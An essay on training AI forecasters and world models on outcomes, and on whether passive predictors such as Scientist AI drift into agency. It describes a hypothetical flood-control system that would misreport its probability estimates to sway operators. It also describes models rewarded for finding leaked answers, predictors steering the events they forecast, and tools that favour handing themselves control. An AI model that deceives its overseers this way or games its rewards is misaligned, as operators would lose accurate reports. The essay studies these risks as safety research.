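Both studies also measured *calibration error*, which compares stated probabilities with how often events happen. If a forecaster gives a group of events an average probability of 80% and only 60% of them happen, the gap for that group is 0.20. Calibration error is the average of these gaps over the whole range of forecasts.

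| Test questions | Forecaster | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,265 from Polymarket | 14-billion model before training | 0.215 | 0.089 |
| | After training, seven forecasts combined | 0.190 | 0.062 |
| | OpenAI's o1 | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| | Market price | 0.151 | 0.043 |
| 293 from Metaculus | Qwen3-32B before training | 0.247 | 0.218 |
| | After training | 0.179 | 0.104 |
| | Qwen3-235B, untrained for forecasting | 0.211 | 0.191 |

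The smaller model overtook o1, a leading reasoning model when the project began, but remained well behind the market. In a simulation, Turtel and colleagues used its forecasts to bet on every test question and made a $52 profit on stakes of $433, compared with $39 using o1's forecasts. Almost all the profit came from questions that the market priced between 40% and 60%. Betting against the market when its price was far from 50% did no better than chance.

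Training improved Qwen3-32B's Brier score by 27% and halved its calibration error, which put it ahead of a model seven times its size. The 27% improvement was from a weak baseline, since the untrained model scored 0.247 and answering 50% to every question scores 0.25. On 500 further questions from the automatic pipeline, the improvement was about 19%. Taking the median of seven forecasts from the untrained model helped only slightly on the Metaculus questions and made the Brier score slightly worse on the others. Training therefore did more than smooth out random variation in the answers.

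The 2025 study rewarded models for how their answers read as well as for whether they were right. At larger scale, some models drifted into gibberish or switched between English and Chinese, so the researchers added an automated scorer that penalised such text and missing explanations, and could give extra reward for a good explanation. Lightning Rod Labs, whose staff led both studies, also markets its own forecasting models.

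*FutureWorld*, the daily system that trains on live outcomes, tested whether the method works when the model has to find its own evidence. Han and colleagues collected candidate questions from 72 websites and reduced about 2,000 a day to a varied set of 500. They trained three small models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, for eight days on two graphics processors. Each model made four attempts at each question, and training reinforced both its search queries and its final reasoning.

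The researchers saved each model after every training day and tested all nine versions, including the untrained one, on the same 500 questions on the same day. Accuracy, Brier scores and calibration generally improved over the eight days of training. The trained models also did better on multiple-choice and numerical questions, although they had trained only on yes-or-no ones. Some beat GPT-5.4 with web search on individual days of a five-day comparison. Because the models forecast events that had not happened yet, the scores could in principle reward them for steering those events, but a model has little opportunity to do so in such a small experiment.

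### Leaks from the future

If the answer leaks to a model before it makes a forecast, training rewards the model for finding the answer. A forecast of 0.99 then gets nearly the maximum score, and the model may learn to be just as confident about events whose answers have not leaked.

A model may have already learned how an event turned out from its earlier training on internet text. To prevent this, *Future-as-Label* used only events that resolved after the model's knowledge cutoff, the date when its original training data end, which requires knowing the cutoff. Thinking Machines' *Forecasting with RL*, a worked training recipe, warns that the early-2025 cutoff for one of its suggested models comes from the model's own answers, and that the model's publisher has not confirmed it. The recipe tests only on events that first appeared on or after the cutoff, and excludes events whose markets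 were open both before and after that date. It also keeps all the markets about one event together, so that the answer to one cannot reveal the answer to another.

Search results can also leak later information, because a page with an old date may have been edited since. In the 2025 study, Turtel and colleagues had OpenAI's o3 look for news that nobody could have known on the forecast date, and dropped the affected test questions. *Curating the Future* (2026) used a stored collection of news instead of live search, both to write questions and to find evidence. A stored collection has to be very large for the model to learn to search. *Reinforcement Learning on Forecasting Will Give Us a Superhuman Forecaster* argues that the training environment needs a cached copy of the internet.

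The choice of questions can give away the answer. Suppose developers collect resolved questions in June, including "Will the minister resign before December?" That question could have resolved by June only if the minister had resigned, since a "no" would not be final until December. A model trained on such questions would learn that deadlines far in the future mean "yes". To prevent this, the 2025 test set included only questions that were due to close before the researchers collected them.

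A model may benefit from recent knowledge even without knowing any outcomes. FutureSearch, a forecasting start-up, examined a sample of search queries by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and found no sign that the model already knew the outcomes. But it could not rule out that the model searched more effectively because its training data ended closer to the events. This advantage matters most when comparing models with different training cutoffs. Live questions, whose outcomes are not yet known, remove the other leaks but not this advantage.

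### Luck, unclear answers and missing ones

Even a correct label depends partly on luck, and the usual remedy is to train on many events. *We should be scaling RL on forecasting* compares the problem to next-word prediction, where an excellent prediction can be penalised because the text contains a typo. Developers make smaller adjustments as training goes on, so that these errors average out. The analogy is encouraging for forecasting, although developers have far fewer forecasting questions than words to train on.

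In *Verifiable Rewards for Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasting*, Singh, Reddy and Chopra (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to estimate a team's chance of winning from a given point in an American football game. Rewarding the model based on the game's actual result failed, partly because the result was so noisy and partly because the updates corrupted the model's written reasoning. They instead based the reward on the share of past games that teams had won from similar positions. They also kept the updates from altering the reasoning, either by having the model answer without writing out reasoning or by excluding the reasoning from the updates. With the new reward and no written reasoning, the model was as well calibrated as the betting market.

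The target in that experiment still came from real outcomes, but from many games instead of one. Football provides thousands of comparable situations. No such record exists for a particular coup or court case, and anyone who builds one has to decide which past cases count as comparable.

A person or a program must also determine how each event turned out. *Future-as-Label* uses a frozen language model for this and discards any question the model cannot answer with high confidence. Turtel and colleagues argue that the model's remaining mistakes only add noise because the forecaster cannot influence it, but mistakes the forecaster cannot influence can still be biased. If the frozen model tends to label unreported events as not having happened, the forecaster will learn to predict what newspapers report. Hubinger and colleagues described a similar problem in which a model learns to predict what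 a camera shows. *FutureWorld* instead finds outcomes with a separate procedure for each website, often by reading structured data such as prices, and uses a language model to remove questions that lack a clear public answer.

*Curating the Future* found that training directly on questions generated automatically from the news made its models worse at forecasting, while training on a carefully filtered set made them better.

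Developers also favour questions that resolve soon. Every training question in *FutureWorld* was due to resolve the next day, and those in *Future-as-Label* took from days to several weeks. A model could do well on the shortest questions by learning that little changes overnight, which would be a poor guide to the next decade. Questions about past events can span longer intervals, but no longer than the time since the model's knowledge cutoff. If the cutoff was 18 months ago, no clean training question can span five years. *OpenForecaster*, a post about the model from *Curating the Future*, reports that training made long-term predictions more consistent with each other. Consistent forecasts can still all be wrong, but researchers can check consistency without waiting for outcomes. For example, a model should not give an event a lower chance of happening by 2035 than by 2030.

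Missing answers may also introduce bias. *FutureWorld* discarded 36% of its questions because no answer was available in time. The discarded questions seem unlikely to resemble the rest, since some concerned events that organisers had postponed or cancelled, and others had outcomes that websites were slow to publish.

Suppose, for example, that 200 of a day's 500 events happen and 300 do not. Websites promptly confirm the outcome for 180 of the events that happened, but for only 140 of those that did not. The system keeps these 320 questions and discards the other 180 (36%). Events happened in 56% of the questions it keeps, compared with 40% of all 500. A model perfectly calibrated on the training data would then overestimate the probability of such events by 16 percentage points on average, and a test set with the same gaps would not reveal the error.

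Han and colleagues mention the lost training signal as a limitation and leave better handling of late answers to future work. In their separate daily benchmark, they wait two days for outcomes, which lets more questions resolve. The training loop could also keep unresolved questions and check them again later, but feedback would be slower.

### Forecasters that search

The models in the 2025 study and *Future-as-Label* receive a fixed set of text and return a probability. They are close to the passive predictor that proponents of non-agentic AI have in mind. *FutureWorld* requires its models to search the web before answering. Training reinforces the searches that lead to better scores, so the models learn to choose actions for the information they return. This is a limited form of agency, since a search normally doesn't change the world, but it goes beyond predicting from given data.

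Systems in forecasting tournaments often do more. GreeneiBot2 won Metaculus's spring 2026 tournament for bots. According to Metaculus, the bot's maker said that it runs several research services in parallel and uses a browser tool to read the pages that will settle a question.

A model that can search can also score well simply by finding a prediction market and copying its price. *FutureWorld* did not block such sites. If a model learns to rely on them, outcome training will have taught it to find other people's forecasts, and its accuracy will be a poor measure of how well it can predict where no market exists.

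### How AI forecasters did in 2026

In September 2026, AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and machines that no AI had won before. The result received wide coverage, including an article from *The Economist* that Jutarnji list published in Croatian as *Stižu superprognostičari* (2026). A month earlier, a bot called laertes was leading the summer Cup, and bots held five of the top ten places. But in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) compared such results to exhibition matches and cautioned that they do not show that AI forecasters are as good as the best human forecasters.

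In a more controlled comparison, bots nearly matched professional forecasters. Metaculus's FutureEval tournament compares a team of the ten best bots with a team of ten professionals on the same questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals led by 0.26 points per question that summer. Two equally good teams would show a gap at least that large about 93% of the time. The professionals had led by 20.03 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026. Four of the ten professionals individually beat every bot in the summer, down from nine in the spring.

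The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026) compared AI systems with superforecasters (people with an exceptional forecasting record) on another benchmark, ForecastBench. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, replied in *Not So Fast* that an AI anchored to market prices will follow the market when it overreacts to news. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) examined the benchmark's market questions, which give forecasters the current price. Among forecasters with enough resolved questions, 442 had done worse than the price and none, including the superforecasters' median, had clearly beaten it. AI systems and superforecasters may therefore score similarly on those questions partly because both see the same price.

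Most of the leading systems whose makers have described them combine a general-purpose model with a research scaffold, and were not trained on forecasting outcomes. In March 2026, Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)* called this the most successful tournament recipe so far. Mantic, a forecasting start-up, had used it to beat most of the professionals in the autumn 2025 Cup. GreeneiBot2 also uses commercial models. In Metaculus' *What AI forecasting strategy works best*, a survey of bot makers from spring 2026, using GPT-5.4 for the final forecast was the feature most strongly linked to a high score, but the survey tested 33 features, so that link could easily be chance. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, likewise described the leaders in November as mostly specialised scaffolds from start-ups, with ordinary chatbots about six months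 behind.

It is less clear whether the top systems in the summer Cup used models trained on outcomes. Mantic, whose bot was in fifth place in late August, was experimenting with outcome training by March, so its later entries may have used such a model. In general, though, the tournaments show how well general-purpose models can forecast when they have good evidence. They do not test whether outcome training produces an honest predictor, because developers trained most of these models on many other things, including human approval.

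Training on outcomes does seem able to bring a weaker model up to the level of the best general-purpose models. Mantic trained gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, on about 10,000 resolved questions. On a scale where always answering 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100, the model rose from 38.6 to 45.8, marginally above the best general-purpose models in the comparison. Without Mantic's research and forecasting tools, it gained 3 points instead of 7. The trained model also made different mistakes from the others. In the best combination of five forecasts, two came from it and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4.

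## Simulators trained to predict the next state

A *world model*, in the engineering sense, takes a description of a situation (the state) and an action, and predicts the next state. In a text game, the state might be a list of objects that includes a dirty dish. If the action is "clean the dish", the next state is the same list with the dish clean. For a web page, the state is the page's structure and the action might be a click. For a robot, the state is a camera image and the action is a movement of the arm. People can simulate long sequences of events by feeding each predicted state back in with another action.

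### What ordinary training rewards

Developers usually train a world model on recorded transitions, each consisting of a state, an action and the state that followed. The model learns to give the recorded next state a high probability, as a language model learns to predict the next word. The outcome is already on record, so no prediction can change it. Critics complain that the score used in this kind of training can favour predictions nobody wants.

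Training a model to minimise squared error can produce blurred images. Many video and weather models are trained this way, which amounts to maximum likelihood if the errors follow a bell curve of fixed width. Squared error works well when the forecast is a probability, as with the Brier score, but not when the forecast is a map or a picture. Suppose a storm will drop 10 mm of rain on either the east or the west side of a valley, with equal chances. A model that picks one side has an error of 0 if it is right and 10² + 10² = 200 if it is wrong, because it predicts rain on the dry side and misses the rain on the other. Its expected error is 100. A forecast of 5 mm on both sides always has an error of 5² + 5² = 50, so training favours it, even though rain on both sides is impossible.

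Meteorologists call this the double penalty. *AIFS-CRPS* (Lang, Alexe and colleagues, 2024) compared weather models at the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), and the one trained on squared error lost more small-scale detail the further ahead it forecast.

Models that predict tokens can also fall into repetition. In the robot videos that *RLVR-World* uses, about 20% of the tokens in each frame are the same as in the frame before, so a model can get those tokens right by copying. The paper's model fell into repetition 48.6% of the time when it generated seven frames in a row.

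When the states are written as text, the score depends on the exact wording. If the record reads "On the countertop you see a mug" and the model predicts "There is a mug on the countertop", most of the words are in the wrong place. *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026) argues that such training puts wording above meaning and can make a model collapse. After a 7-billion-parameter model was trained this way on a household text game, its success rate at the game fell from 13.0% to 2.8%. The training also taught the model to answer without written reasoning, which may explain part of the fall.

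A model with exactly the right probabilities would get the best expected log score, and its samples would be neither blurred nor repetitive. But real models fall short of that, and the score gives as much weight to a trivial token as to an important one.

### Rewarding accurate predictions directly

*RLVR-World* adds a stage of reinforcement learning after ordinary training. A program compares each complete prediction with the recorded next state, using a measure closer to what users want than the ordinary training objective, and the GRPO algorithm makes the better predictions more likely.

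The reward for an accurate prediction depends on the task. For text games, the simplest reward is 1 if the whole prediction is correct and 0 otherwise. A more detailed version reflects the structure of the games. For web pages, the program lists the items that changed and calculates an F1 score, which combines the share of predicted changes that were right with the share of real changes that the model predicted. For robot video, the reward falls as the predicted frames differ more from the real ones, both in their pixels and on a second measure of visual difference.

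| Task | Measure | Before RL | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text games, action changes nothing | Correct predictions | 38.9% | 83.7% |
| Text games, action changes the state | Correct predictions | 24.2% | 33.8% |
| Web pages | F1 score | 49.9% | 65.1% |
| Robot video | Predictions with repetition | 48.6% | 9.9% |

The 1.5-billion-parameter model's overall accuracy on the text games rose from 32.9% to 63.2%, close to GPT-4's 64.8%. But when the action changed something, the small model was right only 33.8% of the time, compared with 51.6% for GPT-4. The published figures imply that the action changed nothing in about 59% of the test cases, and that those cases account for almost nine-tenths of the improvement.

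A few hundred steps of reinforcement learning improved the look of the video model's predicted images more than 150,000 further steps of ordinary training did. Five versions of the model were each trained on a different measure of image quality, and each version generally did best on its own measure. The recorded next state is the correct answer, but people still choose how to measure how close a prediction is to it.

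The exact-match reward discourages honest probabilities. Suppose pulling a lever in a game opens a door 60% of the time. A model that predicts "opens" a fraction q of the time earns 0.6q + 0.4(1 − q) on average, which is highest when q is 1. Training therefore pushes the model to predict that the door always opens, just as the simplest scoring rule pushed the weather forecaster to say sun was certain.

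The video experiments may show this narrowing. A single prediction from the RL-trained model was better than the best of five from the original. But when each model made 100 predictions, the original's best was better, as expected if it still covered a wider range of outcomes.

### Comparing meanings

*Reinforcement World Model Learning* changes how the program compares the predicted and observed next states. An embedding model turns each state's text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The reward is 1 if the two lists are close enough and 0 otherwise.

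In one example from the household game, the action was to go to a countertop. The trained model predicted a knife, a spoon, a bowl, a bottle and a fork. The countertop held a spoon, two forks, three bottles, two butter knives, a mug, two sponges and a spatula. The prediction was roughly right, but there was no bowl, and the only knives were butter knives, when the task was to find a knife. A prediction can score well on overall similarity and still get wrong a detail that decides whether the next action succeeds.

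People therefore also judged the predictions without knowing which model had made them. A prediction counted as correct only if it included everything critical to the task.

| Environment | Reward-based accuracy, before and after | Human-judged accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Household game | 16.8% → 76.2% | 11% → 67% |
| Customer service | 18.9% → 73.8% | 13% → 61% |

The human-judged figures are lower but show nearly the same improvement, so the model did more than learn to score well with the embedding model. When the researchers used a large language model as the judge instead, it sometimes gave high scores to predictions that showed no real understanding of the environment. Comparing embeddings also tended to miss absent fields in a software tool's structured output, so the researchers measured word overlap for those outputs.

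Both this method and *RLVR-World* test whether a prediction agrees with the next state, which in many of these experiments comes from a simulator. The household is a text game, and another language model plays the customers. Its replies make up about 40% of the next states in the customer-service data. A model can predict those replies closely and still be wrong about how real customers would respond.

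### Checking a simulation against itself

A recorded next state is available only for actions that somebody took. If a user steers a video model through an invented sequence of turns, there is no recording to compare the model's output with. Small errors also accumulate, because the model builds each new frame on its own earlier ones. *WorldCycle* (Gu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) addresses the lack of a recording by using actions that cancel out. If the camera moves forward and then back by the same amount, the view should be the same as at the start.

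Their method compares frames along the whole path. In a sequence of three steps forward and three back, the frame after one step should match the frame after five, and the frame after two should match the frame after four. A program tracks points in each pair of frames and measures their average displacement, d. The reward for the pair is exp(−αd), where α is a positive constant, so it is 1 for a perfect match and falls towards 0 as d grows. Another reward compares repeated runs of the same cycle, to encourage each action to have the same effect late in a video as early on.

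This check tests whether a model is consistent with itself, which a false model can also be. For example, if each step really moves the camera 1 metre along a corridor, a model that moves it 2 metres per step can still be self-consistent, and so can a model that never moves it.

| Model | Position after three steps forward | Position after three steps back | Cycle reward | Error at the far end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
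| Accurate | 3 m | 0 m | 1 | 0 m |
| Double steps | 6 m | 0 m | 1 | 3 m |
| Frozen | 0 m | 0 m | 1 | 3 m |

Adding more consistency conditions does not necessarily help. *World Models as Group Actions* (2026) requires that doing nothing changes nothing, that opposite actions cancel, and that two actions in a row have the same effect as their combination. The double-step model meets all three conditions.

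Gu and colleagues guard against such shortcuts with two more rewards, one for following the commanded action and one for visual quality. The action reward should give the frozen model a low score, but neither reward measures whether the scenery matches the real place. Training starts from about 4,000 captioned images, and a single photograph doesn't show what is around the corner. A model that always puts a garden there passes every test, even if the real building has a stairwell there.

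In most of the comparisons, the model generates both frames, so its output helps determine the right answer, although it changes nothing in the outside world. By contrast, a proof checker's rules are fixed in advance, and the system being trained cannot change them.

The training made simulations more consistent. In short videos, the mismatch between paired frames was 44% smaller than with WorldCompass, an earlier method that started from the same base model and rewarded action-following and image quality. On combined movements, such as walking forward while turning, the new model followed commands 55.3% of the time, up from 13.6% for the base model, but WorldCompass had already reached about 50%. In the longest videos, of 381 frames, the error on returning to the start was almost half that of the base model, but action accuracy rose only from 7.3% to 9.5%.

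The method also needs actions that can be undone. Closing a dam's gates, for example, does not bring back the water released by opening them. Gu and colleagues say their check does not apply to bending objects or other lasting changes.

### Passive models built for agents

A world model of this kind predicts what a click or an arm movement would do, but it does not choose which action to take. Engineers build most of these models to train agents or to help agents choose actions.

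In *RLVR-World*, one language model proposes several clicks, the world model predicts the result of each, and another language model scores those results. Simple software then carries out the click with the highest score, which makes the world model part of a system that acts. Better predictions raised the agent's success rate from 12.1% to 14.3%. The researchers also used their video model to test robot control programs without running the robot.

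*Reinforcement World Model Learning* trains the same network first to predict next states and then to act. In the second stage, ordinary reinforcement learning rewarded the network for completing household tasks. It succeeded 87.9% of the time, compared with 81.0% for a network that had skipped the prediction stage. The network could influence the outcome it was scored on only in the second stage, where its actions produced the results that earned the reward, because it could not change the next states it was learning to predict.

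### Weather models

Weather models also predict the next state, but the main ones take no action as input and are not built to control anything. ECMWF's announcement *AIFS-SUBS* (4 December 2026) introduces a model that now produces experimental forecasts up to six weeks ahead. The model uses the state of the global atmosphere today and yesterday to predict the state 24 hours later, and repeats this step about 40 times to reach the sixth week.

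The model produces an ensemble, a set of different possible forecasts, and is trained on a close variant of the continuous ranked probability score. This proper scoring rule is the average distance between the forecasts and the outcome, minus half the average distance between the forecasts. In the valley example, suppose that half of a large ensemble puts the 10 mm of rain on the east side and half on the west. On each side, the forecasts are on average 5 mm from the outcome and 5 mm from each other, so the score is 5 − 2.5 = 2.5, for a total of 5. If every forecast has 5 mm on both sides, the total is 10. Lower scores are better, so training favors the sharp forecasts. Lang and colleagues found no visible blurring, even ten days ahead, in the earlier ECMWF model that introduced this training.

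Most of the training targets come from ERA5, ECMWF's reconstruction of past weather, starting with 1979. The last stage of training also uses ECMWF's operational analyses for 2020 to 2024, the estimates of the atmosphere's state from which ECMWF starts its forecasts. Both sources combine observations with a physics-based model, so the targets are not pure measurements and can contain errors of their own. Schloer, Tietsche and colleagues (2026), in *AIFS-SUBS*, had to replace part of the ERA5 record for 2000 to 2006 because it was too warm in the lower stratosphere. They kept 2007 to 2011 out of training and used those years for testing.

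On the test years, the model matched the overall skill of ECMWF's physics-based system from week two to week six, with smaller systematic biases, but it was noticeably worse for some tropical temperatures in weeks five and six. Its forecasts of the cloud and rain pattern of the Madden–Julian Oscillation, a large tropical weather disturbance, stayed useful for eight days longer. In a live forecasting competition between August 2025 and February 2026, a version trained only on ERA5 scored slightly ahead of the physics-based system on forecasts three and four weeks out. The model uses about 200 times less energy per forecast, though it also works at a coarser resolution and with far fewer atmospheric levels.

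Such a model comes close to the non-agentic ideal within a narrow field. It has few ways to act, the outcomes it was trained on had already been recorded, and it is trained with a proper score, which favours a spread of forecasts that matches the real uncertainty. People use its forecasts to make decisions about farming, energy and water, but those decisions have little effect on the weather being forecast. On 29 November, for example, it forecast a Christmas week about 1°C warmer than normal across most of Europe. An energy company might buy less gas as a result, but that would not change the temperature that week.

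## The case that useful predictors become agents

A weather model stays passive partly because people can do little about the weather. Many other predictions concern things people can change, such as the level of a reservoir or the course of a disease. Critics of non-agentic AI argue that somebody will soon either turn a useful predictor in those fields into an agent, by adding a few lines of code, or replace it with one.

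### From rating moves to making them

The 2025 paper on Scientist AI counts a chess engine as goal-directed and an ordinary classifier as not. In a LessWrong discussion of the paper, Raymond D pointed out that a developer could train a classifier to sort chess moves by quality. The classifier could then play chess if somebody used its ratings to choose moves, without any change to the model.

*Skepticism About DeepMind's "Grandmaster-Level" Chess Without Search* describes a DeepMind model that predicts the chance of winning that Stockfish, a leading chess program, would assign to a move. The model's prediction is one of 128 bins, each covering a range of chances. A program that always makes the top-rated move plays strong chess, but it sometimes draws from a winning position. With a king and rook against a lone king, so many moves share the top bin that the program can alternate between winning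 lines without ever giving checkmate. DeepMind avoided some of these draws by letting Stockfish finish the game.

A chess model trained only to match recorded labels can play well, as Raymond D's argument implies, but it doesn't pursue checkmate as an agent would. Its skill also came from an agent, since Stockfish produced the labels by searching for wins.

The same conversion works for the dam. A short program can turn a flood predictor into a planner:

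1. Read the reservoir level and list the available gate settings.
2. For each setting, ask the predictor how likely the town is to stay dry if the gates move to it.
3. Move the gates to the setting with the highest probability.
4. Wait an hour and start again.

If the predictor returns 0.91, 0.96 and 0.88 for three settings, the program chooses the second. If a programmer changes "highest" to "lowest" in step 3, the program chooses the third and makes a flood more likely, even though the predictor returns the same numbers. The goal is in steps 2 and 3, which training did not shape.

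With five possible settings an hour, there are nearly 10 million sequences for the next ten hours, so planning that far ahead requires a way to propose promising sequences, in addition to the loop. Yudkowsky's 2012 reply to the argument for tool AI focused on this search.

Bengio accepts that a predictor can be turned into an agent. He told Wiblin that with an honest predictor, "you can actually just produce a policy out of it" by asking which actions would achieve a goal. The disagreement is about how much this matters.

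The label argument leaves out how each system came to produce its outputs. Suppose the operators start to ignore any flood warning below 0.9. A system trained to keep the town dry then has an incentive to report 0.95 when its estimate is 0.7, because the operators will move the gates only for the higher number. A predictor trained on old floods has no such incentive. If the developers delete the four-step program, the predictor will only answer questions again, but a network trained to prevent floods may still choose its answers for their effects.

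Raymond D agreed that the proposed measures push away from agency and called the direction promising, but he doubted that developers can easily choose not to build an agent. Any regular path from a predictor's answers to the world may create one by accident. For example, operators who always apply the top-rated setting without thinking are carrying out step 3 themselves.

Accurate advice can also favour handing over control. *Tools want to become agents* argues that a planning tool should consider all of its controller's resources, and the tool itself is one of the most useful. The best plan may therefore be to run it as an agent. A predictor that does no planning could also lead people to hand over control. If they ask whether the town is more likely to stay dry with the software operating the gates directly, the correct answer may well be yes, because the software reacts faster than they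 do.

### The competition argument

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), the pseudonymous essayist Gwern argued that agents will be more intelligent than passive systems and will outcompete them commercially.

The commercial argument is that people want results and usually find advice a poor substitute. *Aren’t AIs just tools?*, a page from If Anyone Builds It that accompanies a book on AI risk, likewise says that the laboratories are making their systems agentic because users want it. In one commercial example, YouTube moved from predicting the next video a user would watch to using REINFORCE, a reinforcement learning algorithm. Human review also limits speed. If a gate decision takes ten minutes, including five for an operator's review, even an instantaneous AI can only double the pace. Review may eventually make decisions worse, too. In "advanced chess", where people play with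 computer assistance, strong players at first chose most of the moves and used the computer to check for blunders. By around 2007, Gwern writes, more and more games were decided by the humans' mistakes, some as trivial as a misclick.

Gwern's argument about intelligence is that agents will be better even at prediction, because they can choose what to compute, read and test. Suppose the town floods when the river rises above some unknown level between 0 and 1,024 centimetres. A learner that receives random past readings, each marked "flooded" or "dry", needs a thousand or more to find the level to within about a centimetre. A learner that chooses which reading to check next needs only ten, because it can halve the range each time.

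Gwern also offers a short proof that the best agent must do at least as well as the best tool, because an agent can always decline to act. The proof assumes the agent has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help, and it compares the best possible systems, not the ones a given budget would buy. Gwern acknowledges that adding these choices makes systems harder to build and can make training much more expensive.

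But many of the "actions" on Gwern's list happen inside the computer, including attention (which gives more weight to some parts of a network's input), the time spent on a hard question, and the choice of training examples. None of them requires rewarding the system for changing the world. In the river example, the ten readings may already be in an archive, and a developer can reward the learner for picking those that most reduce its prediction error. Choosing a reading becomes an intervention only if the reading doesn't exist and somebody has to raise the river to get it.

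AlphaGo, the DeepMind Go program that Gwern uses as an example, learned from the results of its own moves. Predicting human players' moves brought it to professional level, and playing against itself took it beyond any human. But Go has exact rules, so the program could play as many games as it needed without affecting anything outside the computer. Medicine and politics have no simulator that good. An agent in those fields may have to learn from real patients or voters, which is slower and more dangerous.

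Bengio has argued that Scientist AI could be more capable than current systems because it is trained to work out what is true. Wiblin was sceptical, since companies would then presumably be investing in it. Bengio answered that he had not yet published the mathematics, and that fierce competition keeps companies focused on small changes to their current methods. His explanation is plausible, but it also supports Gwern's view that competition can keep a safer design out of the market.

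LawZero's plan to start with a guardrail for other companies' models avoids that contest. It also suits a small organisation, which had about 40 staff in July according to *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* (Patriquin, 2026). A guardrail doesn't have to replace agents, because LawZero can sell it to the companies that deploy them. But it must recognise harmful plans from a system that may be more capable than itself, and each check takes time. Keeping up could be expensive, since a true frontier-scale model would require billions of dollars, according to the summary of Wiblin's interview.

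### Learning causes without acting

Another objection is that a system that only observes can't tell causes from correlations. Suppose the town's archive covers 100 wet weeks. The town flooded in 24 of the 30 weeks when the dam's gates were open, and in 14 of the 70 weeks when they were shut.

In one causal model, opening the gates releases water and causes floods. In another, heavy rain falls in 30% of wet weeks and causes the floods. The operators open the gates in exactly those weeks, but opening them has no effect on the flooding.

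| Chance of a flood | Open gates cause floods | Heavy rain causes both |
|---|---|---|
| In a week when the operators opened the gates | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| In a week when they left the gates shut | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| If somebody locks the gates shut all year | 0.20 | 0.38 |
| If somebody locks the gates open all year | 0.80 | 0.38 |

The two models fit the archive equally well and make the same forecasts as long as the operators keep to their habits. They differ only in what they predict would happen if somebody intervened. A Bayesian predictor that gave them equal prior weight would put the chance of a flood with the gates locked shut at 0.29, the average of the two models' estimates, 0.20 and 0.38. That figure is reasonable given the evidence, but 10,000 more weeks of the same records would not improve it.

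Suppose that a broken motor held the gates shut for 50 wet weeks, and that the town flooded in 19 of them. The first model predicts 10 floods and the second 19. The second model makes this record about 73 times as likely, so a predictor that reads it should strongly favour the rain explanation. The predictor has learned about a cause without moving a gate, because the motor broke for reasons unrelated to the rain. If the motor tended to fail in storms, the comparison would be misleading. Scientists assign treatments at random to avoid this problem.

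Passive learners therefore have a lot of causal evidence. Bengio and colleagues expect their dataset to include medical studies and repeated experimental measurements. Timing also helps because causes come before their effects, but it would not rule out rain as a cause of both the open gates and the floods. A Predictor can also use what engineers have written about the dam, if it allows for their mistakes.

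Recorded experiments can only answer questions that somebody has tested. There may be no experiment on a new gate setting, an unsynthesised drug or the effect of releasing a new AI system's forecasts. The predictor then has to rely on mechanisms it has learned elsewhere, such as the physics of water flow. If those leave several possibilities open, somebody must run an experiment. Scientist AI could suggest one, and people could run it and add the result to the next dataset. The causation argument therefore shows only that somebody must act, and this need not be the predictor. The remaining disadvantage is speed, since an agent that controls a laboratory could run many more experiments in the same time.

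### World models inside agents

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that any agent able to achieve a wide enough range of goals over several steps must have learned a world model, in this case estimated probabilities for the state that follows each action. The theorem seems at first to show that prediction and agency can't be separated.

The proof extracts this model from the agent's choices. Suppose a robot must choose between two goals: making a sticky valve open at most six times in ten attempts, or making it open more than six times. If the two goals require different first moves, the robot's first move shows which goal it is more likely to achieve, and this gives information about how often the valve opens. Repeating the test with thresholds other than six narrows down the probability.

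The error in the extracted probability P is at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

where n is the number of subgoals the agent can achieve in sequence, and δ is how far its success rate may fall short of the best possible. For a transition with P = 0.5 and an agent with δ = 0.1, the bound is about 0.11 when n is 51 and 0.05 when n is 201. Agents that can pursue longer plans must therefore have more accurate models.

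The theorem assumes the agent sees the full state of its environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends it to agents that see only part of the state or act partly at random. The paper also shows that less general agents contain enough information to reconstruct a model.

The theorem doesn't imply the converse, that a world model must contain an agent. As Richens and colleagues explain, planning takes a world model *and a goal* and produces a policy, while their method takes a policy and a goal and recovers the model. A model alone doesn't determine a policy. The dam's operators and a saboteur could use the same model of the river to choose opposite gate settings. The theorem also doesn't show that the agent uses its model to plan, only that its choices contain the information in the model.

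The result still partly supports the critics. Richens and colleagues note that an accurate world model can provide good policies for any well-defined objective without further interaction with the environment. Much of the difficulty of building a capable agent is therefore in building the model, and anyone who has a good one needs to add only a goal and a planner. The extraction method could also help safety researchers by giving them a passive model from a system trained to act.

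In the paper's experiments, the agents learned from records of actions chosen at random in a small simulated world with 20 states, and the method recovered accurate models from those agents. Random actions amount to a randomised experiment, so the agents did not need to choose their own. Acting well also doesn't guarantee that a system has learned the right causes. The paper shows that an agent can be optimal for every goal in one environment without knowing which of two simultaneous variables causes the other, although it needs that knowledge to adapt when the environment changes.

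Myopic agents, which optimize only the immediate result of an action, are also an exception. Richens and colleagues constructed one that behaves optimally whatever the transition probabilities are, so nobody could learn anything about its environment from its choices.

### Putting the agency in the scaffold

LawZero responds to the competition argument by letting the whole system be active while the Predictor stays passive. In the 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues propose putting searches, database lookups and other operations in explicit scaffold code that people can audit. The Predictor would only answer queries from the scaffold.

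The paper sets conditions for using tools. A tool call must be aimed at reducing the error on the current question, and the Predictor may use the result only as information to condition on. Training must not teach the Predictor to steer the world through its calls. New documents must first go through contextualization, so that the Predictor receives a web page's statements as claims rather than as facts. If a learned component chooses the searches, developers should reward it for bringing the Predictor closer to the posterior, not for the searches' effects on the world. The training data may include records of earlier tool use, so the Predictor can learn to anticipate what a search would return.

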